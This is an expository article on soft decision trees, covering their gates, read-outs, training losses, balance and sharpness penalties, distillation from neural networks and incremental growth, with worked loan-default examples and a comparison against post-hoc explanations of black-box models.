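# Soft decision trees trained to be interpretable, compared with post-hoc explanations of black-box models

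## Soft decision trees, black-box models and the two ways of explaining a prediction

A soft decision tree is a machine-learning model that assigns a probability to each branch at a node and follows both, whereas an ordinary decision tree sends the input down only one. Every leaf therefore contributes to the output, which changes smoothly as the tree's parameters change. This allows training by gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections that is also used to train neural networks. Much of the recent interest in soft trees comes from the hope that they can have some of a neural network's accuracy and still be readable.

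Comparing soft decision trees with post-hoc explanations of black-box models means asking whether a tree trained to be interpretable can match a black-box model's accuracy, and whether its explanation offers a reader anything that a post-hoc explanation could not. Both answers depend on which version of the tree is being discussed. A soft tree can turn its leaves into a prediction in more than one way, and the version whose accuracy is reported may differ from the version that people read.

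### Hard trees and black boxes

In an ordinary, or hard, decision tree, each input follows exactly one path to one leaf. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives a small example fitted to simulated bank data. The root tests whether the customer already has a personal loan with the bank, and if so the tree refuses further credit. The next node refuses customers whose balance is below 10,354.5, and the last node approves the remaining customers if they are older than 26.5 years. A refused applicant can trace the refusal to a single test and see what would have changed the decision.

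Each test in that tree compares one feature with a threshold, which makes it an axis-aligned split. An oblique split tests a weighted sum of several features, such as income minus twice the existing debt. One oblique split can replace several axis-aligned ones, but the reader has to keep all the weights in mind, and Marton points out that people have trouble with explanations that involve more than three dimensions. The usual training methods, such as the CART algorithm of 1984, pick the best available split one node at a time, which does not guarantee the best tree overall.

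Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret. Soft trees address only the complexity. A deep neural network passes its input through several layers of learned features, and inspecting the units of a layer one by one helps little. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) explains that the marginal effect of any hidden unit depends on what all the other units in the same layer are doing. Large ensembles of trees are opaque because a person can read each tree but cannot add up several hundred of them mentally.

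### Explaining afterwards, or building to be read

Someone who wants to know why a black-box model refused a loan can use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. The method either fits a simpler model that approximates the black box or estimates how much each feature contributed to the output. LIME and SHAP are the best-known tools. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, whose own computation is supposed to serve as the explanation. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) presents such models as a contrasting paradigm to post-hoc explanation.

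Researchers use these terms less consistently than that contrast suggests. In an appendix, Zschech and colleagues collect conflicting definitions from thirteen earlier works. Miller equates interpretability with explainability. Burkart and Huber distinguish the two and use "explainability" when the prediction model is itself incomprehensible. For Berente and colleagues, interpretability depends on the reader, since one person may understand a model well enough while another does not. On their view, nobody can establish that a tree is interpretable by examining only the tree.

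*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of language models, gives a more mechanical test that also applies to trees. It counts a method as intrinsic if the readable components lie on the model's own computation path, so that modifying one directly alters the output. The thresholds in the bank's tree pass this test because raising the age limit from 26.5 to 30 would deny credit to a 28-year-old who would otherwise have received it. A post-hoc explanation fails because rewriting it doesn't change the black box's output. But the test concerns only where a component is located. Every weight in a neural network also lies on the computation path, and nobody can read a million weights, so an inherently interpretable model also needs computing parts that a person can follow.

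### How a soft tree computes its output

At each internal node of a soft tree sits a gate. In Frosst and Hinton's form it gives the probability of going right:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the list of feature values, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned bias. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probability of going left is 1 − p. Some authors, including Marton, let the gate give the probability of going left instead, which changes only the labels. Because w usually has an entry for every feature, the splits are oblique.

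Suppose the root of a soft decision tree for loan applications weighs two standardised features, income with weight 1.5 and existing debt with weight −0.8, and adds a bias of 0.2. For an applicant with an income of 0.9 and a debt of 0.2, the score is 1.35 − 0.16 + 0.2 = 1.39, and σ(1.39) is about 0.8. The applicant therefore goes right with probability of about 0.8 and left with probability of about 0.2.

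The path probability of a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path to it, with p for each right turn and 1 − p for each left turn. These products add up to 1 over all the leaves. Each leaf holds a distribution over the possible outcomes, which is learned during training and then fixed. Frosst and Hinton call this arrangement a hierarchical mixture of bigots because each leaf gives the same distribution whatever the input. The input affects the prediction only through the gates.

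Suppose the loan tree has two levels. For this applicant, the probability of going right is 0.4 at the left child's gate and 0.6 at the right child's gate. The four leaves, from left to right, hold probabilities of default of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1.

| Route to the leaf | Path probability | Default probability at the leaf | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.108 |
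| left, right | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.064 |
| right, left | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.288 |
| right, right | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.1 | 0.048 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.508 |

### Two read-outs from the same tree

There are two common ways to get a prediction from this table. The averaged read-out multiplies each leaf's default probability by its path probability and adds up the products, which gives a default probability of 0.508. A lender using a threshold of 0.5 would predict default. The top-leaf read-out uses only the leaf with the greatest path probability. That is the rightmost leaf, which has a path probability of 0.48 and a default probability of 0.1, so the same lender would predict no default for the same applicant.

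The top-leaf read-out depends only on two gates and one leaf. The root gate and the next gate both gave the right branch the higher probability, and the leaf at the end of that route holds a default probability of one in ten.

The averaged prediction of 0.508 has no such account. The three leaves off the main route together hold 0.52 of the weight, and they push the average above the threshold for default. Even a gate that is not on the main route, and so does not appear in the short explanation, can change the verdict. If the left child's gate gave 0.9 instead of 0.4, the path probabilities of the two left-hand leaves would become 0.02 and 0.18, and the average would fall to 0.498. The averaged verdict would flip to no default, while the top-leaf prediction would not change. Anyone who scores the averaged prediction and then shows people the main route is explaining a different model from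 the one they scored.

The difference in length grows quickly with depth. A path through a full tree of depth d passes d gates, but the whole tree contains 2^d − 1. At depth 8, a depth that Frosst and Hinton used, a path passes 8 of the tree's 255 gates. They found that averaging over the leaves gave marginally better test accuracy, though they didn't report how much better, and made the explanation of a single case exponentially more complex. They therefore used the top leaf as the model's output throughout, so their accuracy figures are for the output with the short explanation, although the training loss still includes all the leaves.

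If the top leaf has path probability P, the default probabilities from the two read-outs can differ by at most 1 − P, the total path probability of the other leaves. For the loan applicant, that limit is 0.52 and the actual gap is 0.408. If the top leaf's path probability were 0.95, the gap could not exceed 0.05, and the choice of read-out would matter only for applicants very near the decision threshold.

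Sharp splits, meaning gates whose output is near 0 or 1 for almost every input, push P towards 1. Multiplying the input of every gate in the example by ten brings the root's output to almost exactly 1 and the right child's to 0.98. The averaged default probability drops to about 0.11, and both read-outs now predict no default. They agree only because the averaged prediction has changed, so sharpening a trained tree can alter its predictions.

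Choosing the top leaf also improves readability only to a limited extent. Marton observes that it helps with individual cases but does not make the whole tree easier to understand. It does not simplify the gates either. On images of 28 by 28 pixels, one gate has 784 weights, and a path of eight gates has over six thousand. Frosst and Hinton could show these weights as pictures, which is possible for images and board games but rarely for loan applications. A soft tree can be accurate and a reader may still learn almost nothing from it, as *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) found with a plain soft tree that performed almost as well as a neural network.

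### From mixtures of experts to readable trees

In *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, Jordan and Jacobs (1994) described a soft tree with gating networks at its internal nodes and simple linear models, called "experts", at its leaves. Soft trees were not originally designed for explanation, and in the memo version Jordan and Jacobs (1993) gave a statistical reason for the soft splits. Dividing the data into separate regions leaves fewer examples in each, which makes the estimates less stable, whereas a soft boundary lets examples on one side inform the fit on the other. They also noted that the size of a gate's weights controls its sharpness. Large weights produce a nearly hard split, and with weights of zero the gate mixes both sides equally for every input.

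In *Globally optimal fuzzy decision trees for classification and regression*, Suárez and Lutsko (1999) replaced the splits of a finished CART tree with soft ("fuzzy") ones and tuned them all together, using a rule similar to the backpropagation that trains neural networks. They described the result as "remaining easily interpretable". Medina-Chico, Suárez and Lutsko (2001) were more guarded in *Backpropagation in Decision Trees for Regression*, which put linear models at the leaves. They acknowledged that some interpretability is lost because no single leaf is responsible for the prediction, and added that the tuned model can differ significantly from the original CART tree. The original tree's diagram is therefore not a reliable explanation of the tuned model.

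*Soft Decision Trees* (İrsoy, Yıldız and Alpaydın, 2012) uses both the name and the sigmoid gate. It grows the tree one split at a time, starting each split from the best hard one and keeping it only if the error on held-out data falls. On ten regression data sets, the soft trees always had fewer nodes than hard trees, with significantly lower error on six and a tie on four. On the California data, soft trees averaged 3 nodes (one gate and two leaves), while hard trees averaged 201. In classification, soft trees did better on three data sets, worse on two and tied on five, and they were clearly less accurate on spam detection (78.4 per cent against 90.1). İrsoy and colleagues argue that the smaller size makes up for the added complexity of the nodes. However, they did not test whether people could understand the trees, and a gate that weighs every feature is harder to understand than a test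 of one.

Frosst and Hinton made explanation the main purpose of their soft decision tree. They fixed the size of the tree in advance and trained all its gates and leaves at once. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 reached at most 94.45 per cent test accuracy, against 99.21 per cent for a neural network. When they trained the tree on a blend of the true labels and the network's predictions, a technique called distillation, it reached 96.76 per cent.

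Frosst and Hinton proposed discarding the network at test time and letting the distilled tree make the decisions, though another team could use the tree as a post-hoc explanation of the network. In their proposal, a path through the tree explains the model in use. It does not explain how the network reached 99.21 per cent accuracy, because the tree, in their words, "works in a completely different way". The tree was about two and a half percentage points less accurate than the network.

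### The case for readable models, and the reply

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models from the start for high-stakes decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. A post-hoc explanation is a second model, and it cannot match the black box everywhere, because then it could replace the black box. An explanation that is right in 90% of cases is wrong for the rest, and the person relying on it does not know which cases those are. Even an explanation that matches the black box's predictions may misrepresent how it makes them. For example, an explanation of a model that predicts re-arrest might refer to race when the model uses only age and criminal history, because these are correlated in the data. Rudin also calls the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth when the data have meaningful features. One of her examples is a model of three rules, based on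 age and the number of past crimes, that predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts that needs more than 130 inputs. The usual reply is that interpretable models may still be less accurate, and that a wrong diagnosis does harm even when the model's reasoning is clear.

That reply still dominates in practice. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) describes a prevailing preference for post-hoc methods and attributes it to the assumption that the trade-off is inevitable. That assumption looks weak for tabular data, such as the rows and columns of a typical loan file. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) found no strict trade-off there. But the models it singles out are generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for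 each feature, and their good results are not evidence that a soft tree will do as well. Broad comparisons are also recent. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which covers sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets, calls systematic evaluations scarce. It finds that some interpretable methods predictably beat others on regression tasks, so interpretable models as a class have no single accuracy to compare.

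Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that interpreting a black box can yield scientific knowledge if the interpretation is validated empirically. It compares post-hoc explanation with the way human experts perform reliably and rationalise afterwards. This position is reasonable for a laboratory, where a researcher can test the suggested mechanism by experiment, but a defendant at a bail hearing cannot do so. Oh and Rudin may therefore disagree less than their titles suggest.

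Rudin describes an interpretable model as one constrained in form so that it is useful to someone. For structured data she often looks for sparsity because, she argues, people can handle only about seven things at once. A soft tree straight out of training, with 255 gates that each weigh every feature, meets neither condition. Her argument supports soft trees only to the extent that training, usually with penalty terms in the loss, can make their gates few, sharp and simple without losing the accuracy that made them attractive.

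## Training the tree and keeping all its branches in use

The programmer can fix the depth of a soft decision tree before training, as Frosst and Hinton did, or start with a small tree and add gates where it predicts badly. A fixed depth is easier to program, but each extra level roughly doubles the number of parameters. For MNIST images of 784 pixels, a tree of depth 4 has 15 gates and about 12,000 parameters, while a tree of depth 8 has 255 gates and about 203,000.

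The lower gates also have little data to learn from. If every gate split its inputs evenly, each of the 128 gates in the bottom row of a depth-8 tree would receive less than 1 per cent of the training set. Frosst and Hinton say this is why soft trees start to overfit (fit accidents of the training data) with fewer parameters than neural networks do.

### Two losses for the same tree

Gradient descent needs a loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. If a leaf gives probability q to the outcome that occurred, its loss is −log q, with natural logarithms throughout. A soft tree consults all its leaves at once, and there are two workable ways to combine them. The path-weighted loss scores each leaf separately and then averages the scores:

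L₁ = −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ Σ_k T_k log Q_ℓk

The loss of the averaged prediction blends the leaves first and scores the blend:

L₂ = −Σ_k T_k log(Σ_ℓ P_ℓ Q_ℓk)

Here P_ℓ is the path probability of leaf ℓ, Q_ℓk is that leaf's probability for outcome k, and T_k is the target. When the label is certain, T_k is 1 for the true outcome and 0 for the others. Suppose the loan applicant from the earlier example did not default.

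| Route to the leaf | Path probability | Probability of no default | Leaf loss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.12 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.276 |
| left, right | 0.08 | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.129 |
| right, left | 0.32 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.737 |
| right, right | 0.48 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.051 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | | 1.19 |

The path-weighted loss is about 1.19. The averaged prediction gives "no default" a probability of 0.492, so its loss is −log 0.492, or about 0.71. The path-weighted loss is never the smaller of the two, because −log is convex.

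The losses also differ in how strongly they correct a wrong leaf. The path-weighted loss weights the third leaf's correction by its path probability, 0.32. The loss of the averaged prediction weights it by the leaf's share of the probability for the correct outcome, which is 0.32 × 0.1 / 0.492, or about 0.065. The correction is therefore about a fifth as strong, and most of the learning happens in the fourth leaf, which was already right.

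When the target is uncertain, the two losses can favour different trees. Suppose that 40 per cent of applicants with exactly these features default. The path-weighted loss is an average of the leaves' own losses, so no mixture can have a lower loss than the best single leaf. If the leaves' predictions are fixed, the lowest path-weighted loss is 0.98, with all the weight on the fourth leaf. For the averaged prediction, a weight of 0.375 on the third leaf and 0.625 on the fourth gives a default probability of exactly 0.4 and a loss of 0.67, the minimum for this target. The path-weighted loss could also reach 0.67, but only if a single leaf's own prediction became 0.4.

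In the blended solution, the top leaf holds a default probability of 0.1, although the true rate is 0.4. An explanation based only on the main route therefore gives a badly wrong figure, even though the tree has trained perfectly. The path-weighted loss pushes each leaf's prediction to be correct by itself, so it suits explanations that use only the top leaf.

In his lecture notes *Mixtures of Experts*, on the wider family of models to which soft trees belong, Hinton draws a similar distinction for numerical predictions. He explains that comparing the average of all the predictors with the target makes them cooperate, because each one compensates for the combined error of the rest, while comparing each predictor with the target separately makes them specialise. But a loss on the combined prediction does not always lead a model to blend its predictors. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of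 Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) trained several small expert networks and a gating network to recognise vowels, with a loss that, like L₂, uses the logarithm of a weighted sum. By the end of training, the gating network nearly always gave one expert a weight near 1.

*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) explains that training a tree on only the top leaf's output from the start fails because the gates receive no useful gradient. Its method starts by sending each input to several leaves, for example four, and gradually reduces the number. In a final phase, each input uses one leaf, and only the leaves continue to learn. For part of that phase, each leaf also trains on inputs for which it is the second choice, so that it learns from cases near its boundary.

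Frosst and Hinton's description of their loss in words matches the path-weighted version, but their equation 3 does not. As printed, it reads

L = −log(Σ_ℓ P_ℓ Σ_k T_k log Q_ℓk)

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the sum in the brackets is negative unless every leaf in use gives the right answer a probability of 1. For the loan applicant, the formula requires the logarithm of −1.19, which is not a real number. Removing the outer logarithm gives L₁, which is presumably the intended loss. Moving the inner logarithm outside the sum over leaves gives L₂ instead, and training with L₂ may produce a tree whose leaves make sense only in combination.

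### Why a gate can stop learning

The gradient shows how a gate learns. Write z for the gate's score, w·x + b, and p for its output. Under the path-weighted loss, one input contributes

∂L₁/∂z = P · p(1 − p) · (L_right − L_left)

P is the probability that the input reaches the gate, p(1 − p) is the slope of the sigmoid, and the last bracket is the difference between the input's average losses in the two subtrees below the gate.

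At the root of the loan tree, P is 1, the slope is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the expected losses are 0.98 on the right and 2.03 on the left. The gradient is about −0.167, so raising the score would reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.1, one update moves the bias from 0.2 to 0.217, the income weight from 1.5 to 1.515 and the debt weight from −0.8 to −0.797. A similar applicant will then have a slightly higher probability of going right.

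Suppose the root gave the same applicant an output of 0.001. Going right would still halve the expected loss, but the slope would drop from 0.16 to 0.001, and the correction would shrink with it. If the gate gives nearly every input such an output, it barely changes. The leaves on the neglected side hardly learn either, because their path probabilities are tiny, so that side never predicts well enough for training to send more inputs there. Frosst and Hinton found that training tended to get stuck on such plateaus without a countermeasure. If the root of a depth-8 tree is stuck, the 127 gates on one side go unused, and the tree behaves like one of depth 7.

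Switching to the loss of the averaged prediction does not help, since its gradient contains the same slope. Using a different gate can make the problem worse. *The Tree Ensemble Layer* (2020) replaces the sigmoid with a smooth-step function that reaches exactly 0 and 1 outside a chosen range. This lets a program skip branches, but the gradient is zero outside the range, so a very narrow range can leave many gates with no gradient. For a similar reason, *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* starts training at a temperature of 1, where the sigmoid is not yet steep, and lowers it gradually.

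An unused branch is not always a fault. In Nowlan and Hinton's vowel experiments, many experts ended with negligible weight, often leaving less than half of the original parameters in effective use. They thought this partly explained why the mixtures did well on new speakers. Having fewer gates may also make a tree easier to read. But the vowel experts started with equal weights and fell out of use because other experts did better, whereas a soft tree's branch can fall out of use early because of an unlucky start, before it is clear whether it would have been useful.

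### The balance penalty

Frosst and Hinton's countermeasure is a penalty term that charges each gate for sending most of its inputs to one side. It needs a measure of how much a gate sends to the right. Inputs that rarely reach the gate should count for little, so the average weights each input by its probability of arriving:

α = Σ_x P(x) p(x) / Σ_x P(x)

Suppose two applicants reach the left child's gate with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, and the gate's outputs for them are 0.4 and 0.7. Then α is (0.08 + 0.63) / 1.1, or about 0.65, which is closer to the output for the applicant who usually gets there. The penalty is the cross-entropy between an even split and the actual one:

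C = −λ [0.5 log α + 0.5 log(1 − α)]

The total penalty is the sum of this quantity over all the gates, multiplied by λ. With λ = 1, a gate's penalty is 0.693 for an even split, 1.204 for a 90/10 split and 2.31 for a 99/1 split. Even a perfectly balanced gate has a nonzero penalty, but only the differences between penalties affect training.

The penalty can move a stuck gate even though its gradient passes through the same flat sigmoid that stopped the gate from learning. The penalty's derivative with respect to α is λ(α − 0.5) / (α(1 − α)). If the gate gives all its inputs roughly the same output, the slope of the sigmoid is about α(1 − α), which cancels the denominator and leaves a gradient of about λ(α − 0.5) for the gate's bias. The penalty therefore pushes a gate stuck at 0.001 towards 0.5 with a gradient of almost λ/2 in size, however flat the sigmoid has become.

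The cancellation does not work for a gate that already separates its inputs sharply. If a gate outputs 0.999 for about 90 per cent of inputs and 0.001 for the rest, its α is about 0.9, but its slope is near zero for every input. The penalty's gradient with respect to the bias is then about 90 times smaller than for a gate that outputs 0.9 for every input. The penalty is therefore good at correcting gates that ignore their inputs but poor at rebalancing gates that separate them sharply.

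Whether a sharp, uneven split needs rebalancing depends on the data. If one loan applicant in ten defaults, a root gate that separated defaulters from the rest perfectly would incur a penalty of 1.204, while one that divided the applicants in half arbitrarily would incur a penalty of 0.693. Frosst and Hinton assumed that fairly equal use of the two sides would usually suit a classification task, and they report that the penalty increased accuracy. But they recognised that the assumption weakens further down the tree, where a gate may handle only two classes in unequal proportions.

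They therefore multiplied the strength of the penalty by 2^−d, where d is the depth of the gate. The penalty has full strength at the root, half strength at the root's children, and 1/128 strength at the bottom gates of a depth-8 tree. Since the number of gates doubles at each level, every level has the same total weight. The decay does not help in the loan example, because the uneven split there is at the root.

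Training on small batches also makes α vary widely from batch to batch at deep gates. In a batch of 256 inputs, a gate at depth 7 receives only about two on average, even if all the splits above it are balanced. Frosst and Hinton therefore used a running average of α, over a window that grows exponentially with depth. If the window doubles at each level, every gate's average is based on roughly the same number of inputs. They found that the decay and the longer windows together gave much better test accuracy, though they published no figures comparing accuracy with and without them.

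The penalty depends only on a gate's average output over the inputs, so it does not measure whether the gate separates them. A gate that outputs 0.5 for every applicant separates no one, but its α is 0.5 and it receives the minimum penalty of 0.693, the same as a gate that sends half of the applicants right and half left with near certainty.

In *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data*, Bertsimas, Everest and colleagues (2024) used a related penalty, which compares the total weight each leaf receives with a uniform distribution over all the leaves. This stopped the data from gathering in a few leaves, but each input then tended to spread over several. They had to add a separate penalty against that spreading, and any tree meant to be read would probably need one too.

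### Learning from a neural network

So far the targets have been the true labels. In distillation, the programmer blends those labels with the probabilities that an already trained network gives for the same inputs. This network is called the teacher. If it gives the loan applicant a default probability of 0.3 and the true outcome is no default, an equal blend sets the target at 0.15.

A target of 0.15 indicates that the applicant repaid but was a borderline case, which a label of 0 cannot show. This detail helps the lower gates most because they have so few examples. The network can also label data with unknown outcomes, as Frosst and Hinton suggested, which gives the tree more to train on. Distillation also makes the choice of loss more important, because almost every target is now uncertain and L₁ and L₂ diverge on uncertain targets.

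The MNIST gain was one of three that Frosst and Hinton reported in 2017, all in terms of test accuracy.

| Data set | Tree depth | Trained on labels | Distilled | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect-4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (ensemble of networks) |

The Connect-4 task is to predict the final result of a board game from a position, and the Letter task is to identify a capital letter from simple numerical measurements. The gains from distillation are similar, between two and three percentage points. However, they closed almost half of the gap between the tree and the network on MNIST and only about a sixth on Letter, where the tree remained 14.9 points behind. Letter is also the data set most like a loan file, because its inputs are separate measurements rather than an image or a board.

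These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since Bertsimas and colleagues later passed 98 per cent on MNIST with single soft trees and no teacher, though their trees had more elaborate leaves and used the averaged read-out. In 2017, distillation offered a better tree whose decisions could still be explained. On Connect-4, the weights of the root gate separated games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre, a distinction that a person can check against the game itself.

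Frosst and Hinton did not report fidelity, meaning how often the tree and the network agreed, but its range can be calculated from their accuracies. On MNIST the tree was wrong in 3.24 per cent of cases and the network in 0.79 per cent, so they must have disagreed on between 2.45 and 4.03 per cent. On Letter the same reasoning gives between 14.9 and 23.1 per cent. A tree that disagrees with the ensemble on at least one letter in seven is a poor explanation of the ensemble, even if it is an improved model in its own right.

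A small tree may be unable to express what the network has learned. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) treats distillation as a mathematical problem in which the algorithm can inspect the teacher itself and tries to find a simpler model that rarely disagrees with it. If every possible teacher has a perfect match among the simpler models, distillation needs only on the order of log(1/δ)/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε with failure probability δ, however large the families of models are. If no perfect match exists, even finding the best available approximation may take a great many examples.

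Boix-Adserà also gives an efficient method for extracting a hard tree from a network. The network must already compute a tree implicitly, and the tree's intermediate steps must be readable as weighted sums of the network's internal values. The method works on yes-or-no features and does not train a soft tree. It supports the general idea that a teacher can reduce the amount of data needed, but there is no reason to expect a network trained on images or loan files to meet these conditions.

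A teacher network that has memorised its training labels will mostly repeat them, so its predictions add little as targets for the tree. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026), which distils large pretrained models for tabular data into ensembles of trees, avoids this by collecting the teacher's labels "out of fold", meaning that the teacher labels each part of the data without access to the true labels for that part. The resulting ensembles are no easier to read than other ensembles, but the same precaution applies to a single soft tree.

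### Growing the tree where it predicts worst

A full tree doubles its leaves with every level, so the best number of leaves may lie between the sizes of two full trees. *Distributed Decision Trees* (2014) describes how İrsoy and colleagues grew their trees one split at a time, using gradient descent to adjust each new gate's weights and the values of its two children. Marton describes a later method, Adaptive Neural Trees, that uses the loss on held-out data to decide whether to split a node or deepen an existing path. Training a trial split at every leaf becomes slow as the tree grows. Bertsimas and colleagues estimate that each trial takes about a second on a graphics processor, and a large tree may need hundreds or thousands of trials for each split it adds.

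Their DeepTree algorithm avoids the trials by choosing the leaf first:

1. For each leaf, multiply the loss on every training input by the path probability with which that input reaches the leaf, and add up the products.
2. Exclude leaves that receive less than a set minimum of total weight, and pick the one with the largest loss among the rest.
3. Train a new gate with two leaves to take its place, while the rest of the tree stays fixed and continues to contribute to the output.
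4. Insert the new piece, and after every few insertions retrain the whole tree.

The first step uses each leaf's total loss rather than its average. A leaf with the equivalent of 400 applicants and a mean loss of 0.3 scores 120, so it ranks ahead of a leaf with 50 applicants and a mean loss of 0.9, which scores 45. This favours splits that affect many people, but it can waste a split when a large loss comes from outcomes that no feature in the data can predict.

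Bertsimas and colleagues started from full trees and added between 8 and 32 leaves. In one test, the trees predicted deaths among intensive-care patients from 14 risk factors. Performance was measured by the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived. Adding 8 leaves to a full tree of depth 4 raised the AUC from 70.76 to 72.58 per cent. The resulting 24-leaf tree also did better than a full tree of depth 6, which had 64 leaves and reached 71.42 per cent. On MNIST, where the full trees were already accurate, adding leaves made almost no difference. Each DeepTree leaf computes a weighted sum of the features rather than storing a fixed distribution, so a tree with fewer leaves may still contain a lot to read.

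Splitting a leaf by copying it into both new leaves keeps the tree's predictions unchanged, but it can create a branch that never learns. Temel (2026), in *Four Ways to Grow a Classifier*, proves that the new gate's gradient is then exactly zero, because sending an input left or right makes no difference to the output. If the gate starts at 0.5, the two leaves also receive identical updates and stay identical. The balance penalty cannot help, because it is already at its minimum when the gate outputs 0.5 for every input.

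Temel tested this by deepening trees from one level to four. On a ten-class set of small digit images, trees deepened with exact copies reached 36.9 per cent accuracy, while those deepened with slightly randomised copies reached 92.1 per cent. Compared with trees trained at full depth from the start, trees deepened with exact copies on average lost no accuracy on 13 two-class data sets and 40.2 percentage points on seven data sets with more classes. A tree deepened with exact copies still had only the two distinct leaves it began with, which is enough for two classes. Its diagram would show sixteen leaves and fifteen gates, but fourteen of the gates had no effect on any prediction.

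Changing the size of the random differences or aiming them at the tree's current errors had little effect. Temel recommends checking, on the first batch after any growth step, that the new parameters have nonzero gradients. Once the zero-gradient fault was fixed, trees grown one leaf at a time came within 2.3 points of full depth-6 trees on eight multi-class data sets, with 23 per cent of the splits.

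## Penalties that make splits sharp and readable

A tree that uses all its branches can still be hard to read. An applicant's path probability may spread over many leaves, so that no single route explains the prediction, and each gate may weigh every item in the loan file. Sharp splits address the first problem by sending each applicant almost entirely down one branch, and sparse splits address the second by using only a few features. A gate can have one property without the other. For example, a gate that adds up 40 features and outputs 0.999 is sharp but not sparse. A gate that tests only income is sparse, but if its output always stays between 0.45 and 0.55, it barely separates the applicants.

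### Steepness and entropy

The most direct control over sharpness is steepness, written γ, which multiplies a gate's score before it enters the sigmoid function:

p = σ(γ(w·x + b))

Steepness is the inverse of temperature, so γ = 5 means a temperature of 0.2. Raising the steepness from 1 to 5 at all three gates of the loan tree moves most of the applicant's path probability to the rightmost leaf.

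| Route to the leaf | Default probability at the leaf | Path probability, γ = 1 | Path probability, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.0009 |
| left, right | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.0001 |
| right, left | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.116 |
| right, right | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.883 |
| Averaged default probability | | 0.508 | 0.194 |

Both read-outs now predict no default, but their figures still differ (0.19 and 0.1). Nearly all of the difference comes from the right child's gate, where the applicant is close to the boundary and the output rises only from 0.6 to 0.88. An applicant exactly on a boundary gets an output of 0.5 at any steepness. With γ = 5, a gate's output lies between 0.05 and 0.95 for every score within about 0.59 of zero, so a tree's sharpness depends on how many applicants have scores in that range.

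Multiplying all the weights and biases by five has exactly the same effect as multiplying the steepness by five. Training can therefore sharpen a gate by enlarging its weights, or undo a high steepness by shrinking them. A penalty term lets the programmer ask for sharpness directly, and one natural choice is the entropy of an input's path probabilities:

H = −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ log P_ℓ

The entropy is zero when one leaf has all the path probability and greatest when all the leaves share it equally. With four leaves, the maximum is 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For the loan applicant, the entropy falls from about 1.17 to 0.37 nats when the steepness rises from 1 to 5.

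For a single gate with score z, output p and a steepness of 1, the derivative of the entropy is −z · p(1 − p). The penalty therefore pushes the score further from zero. This push is absent at an output of exactly 0.5, strongest at about 0.82, and fades as the output approaches 1. Early in training, the sign of a gate's score depends mostly on its random starting weights. A strong entropy penalty can drive the score to where the sigmoid is flat, and the gradient of the prediction loss is then too small to reverse the sign easily, as on the plateaus that Frosst and Hinton described. Starting with a weak penalty and strengthening it gradually allows the prediction loss to determine the sign first. The entropy is also zero if every applicant goes to the same leaf, so the tree still needs a balance penalty.

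Entropy penalties on other quantities do not have the same effect. For example, *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (2026) describes a penalty that sharpens the model's belief as it moves down a sampled path. A model's prediction can be nearly certain while its path probability is still spread widely across the leaves. This happens when, for instance, every leaf predicts default with near certainty.

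### The sample penalty

Bertsimas and colleagues introduced a different term, the sample penalty, to counteract the spreading that their balancing penalty caused. It compares an input's path probabilities with a uniform distribution over the leaves and rewards distance from it. For one input and a tree with n leaves, the formula is

L_S = Σ_ℓ [(1/n) log P_ℓ + (1 − 1/n) log(1 − P_ℓ)]

and the penalty is the average over all inputs. Bertsimas and colleagues call this a cross-entropy, but a cross-entropy has a minus sign in front. The sign they print is nevertheless the one the method needs. Training minimises the loss, and making this expression small makes the cross-entropy large, which moves the path probabilities away from uniform. Their formula for the balancing penalty does start with a minus sign. It works only if that sign applies to both logarithms, which the printed version leaves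 unclear because it has no brackets.

The sample penalty has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a path probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore always reduce the total loss by lowering some leaf's path probability further. As a result, the penalty does not always favour one dominant leaf. The table compares the penalty with the entropy for five ways of distributing an applicant's probability over four leaves.

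| Path probabilities | Entropy | Sample penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 in each leaf | 1.39 | −2.25 |
| 0.12, 0.08, 0.32, 0.48 (loan tree, γ = 1) | 1.17 | −2.57 |
| 0.0009, 0.0001, 0.116, 0.883 (loan tree, γ = 5) | 0.37 | −6.31 |
| 0.91 in one leaf, 0.03 in each of the others | 0.40 | −4.53 |
| One third in each of three leaves, a millionth in the fourth | 1.10 | −5.19 |

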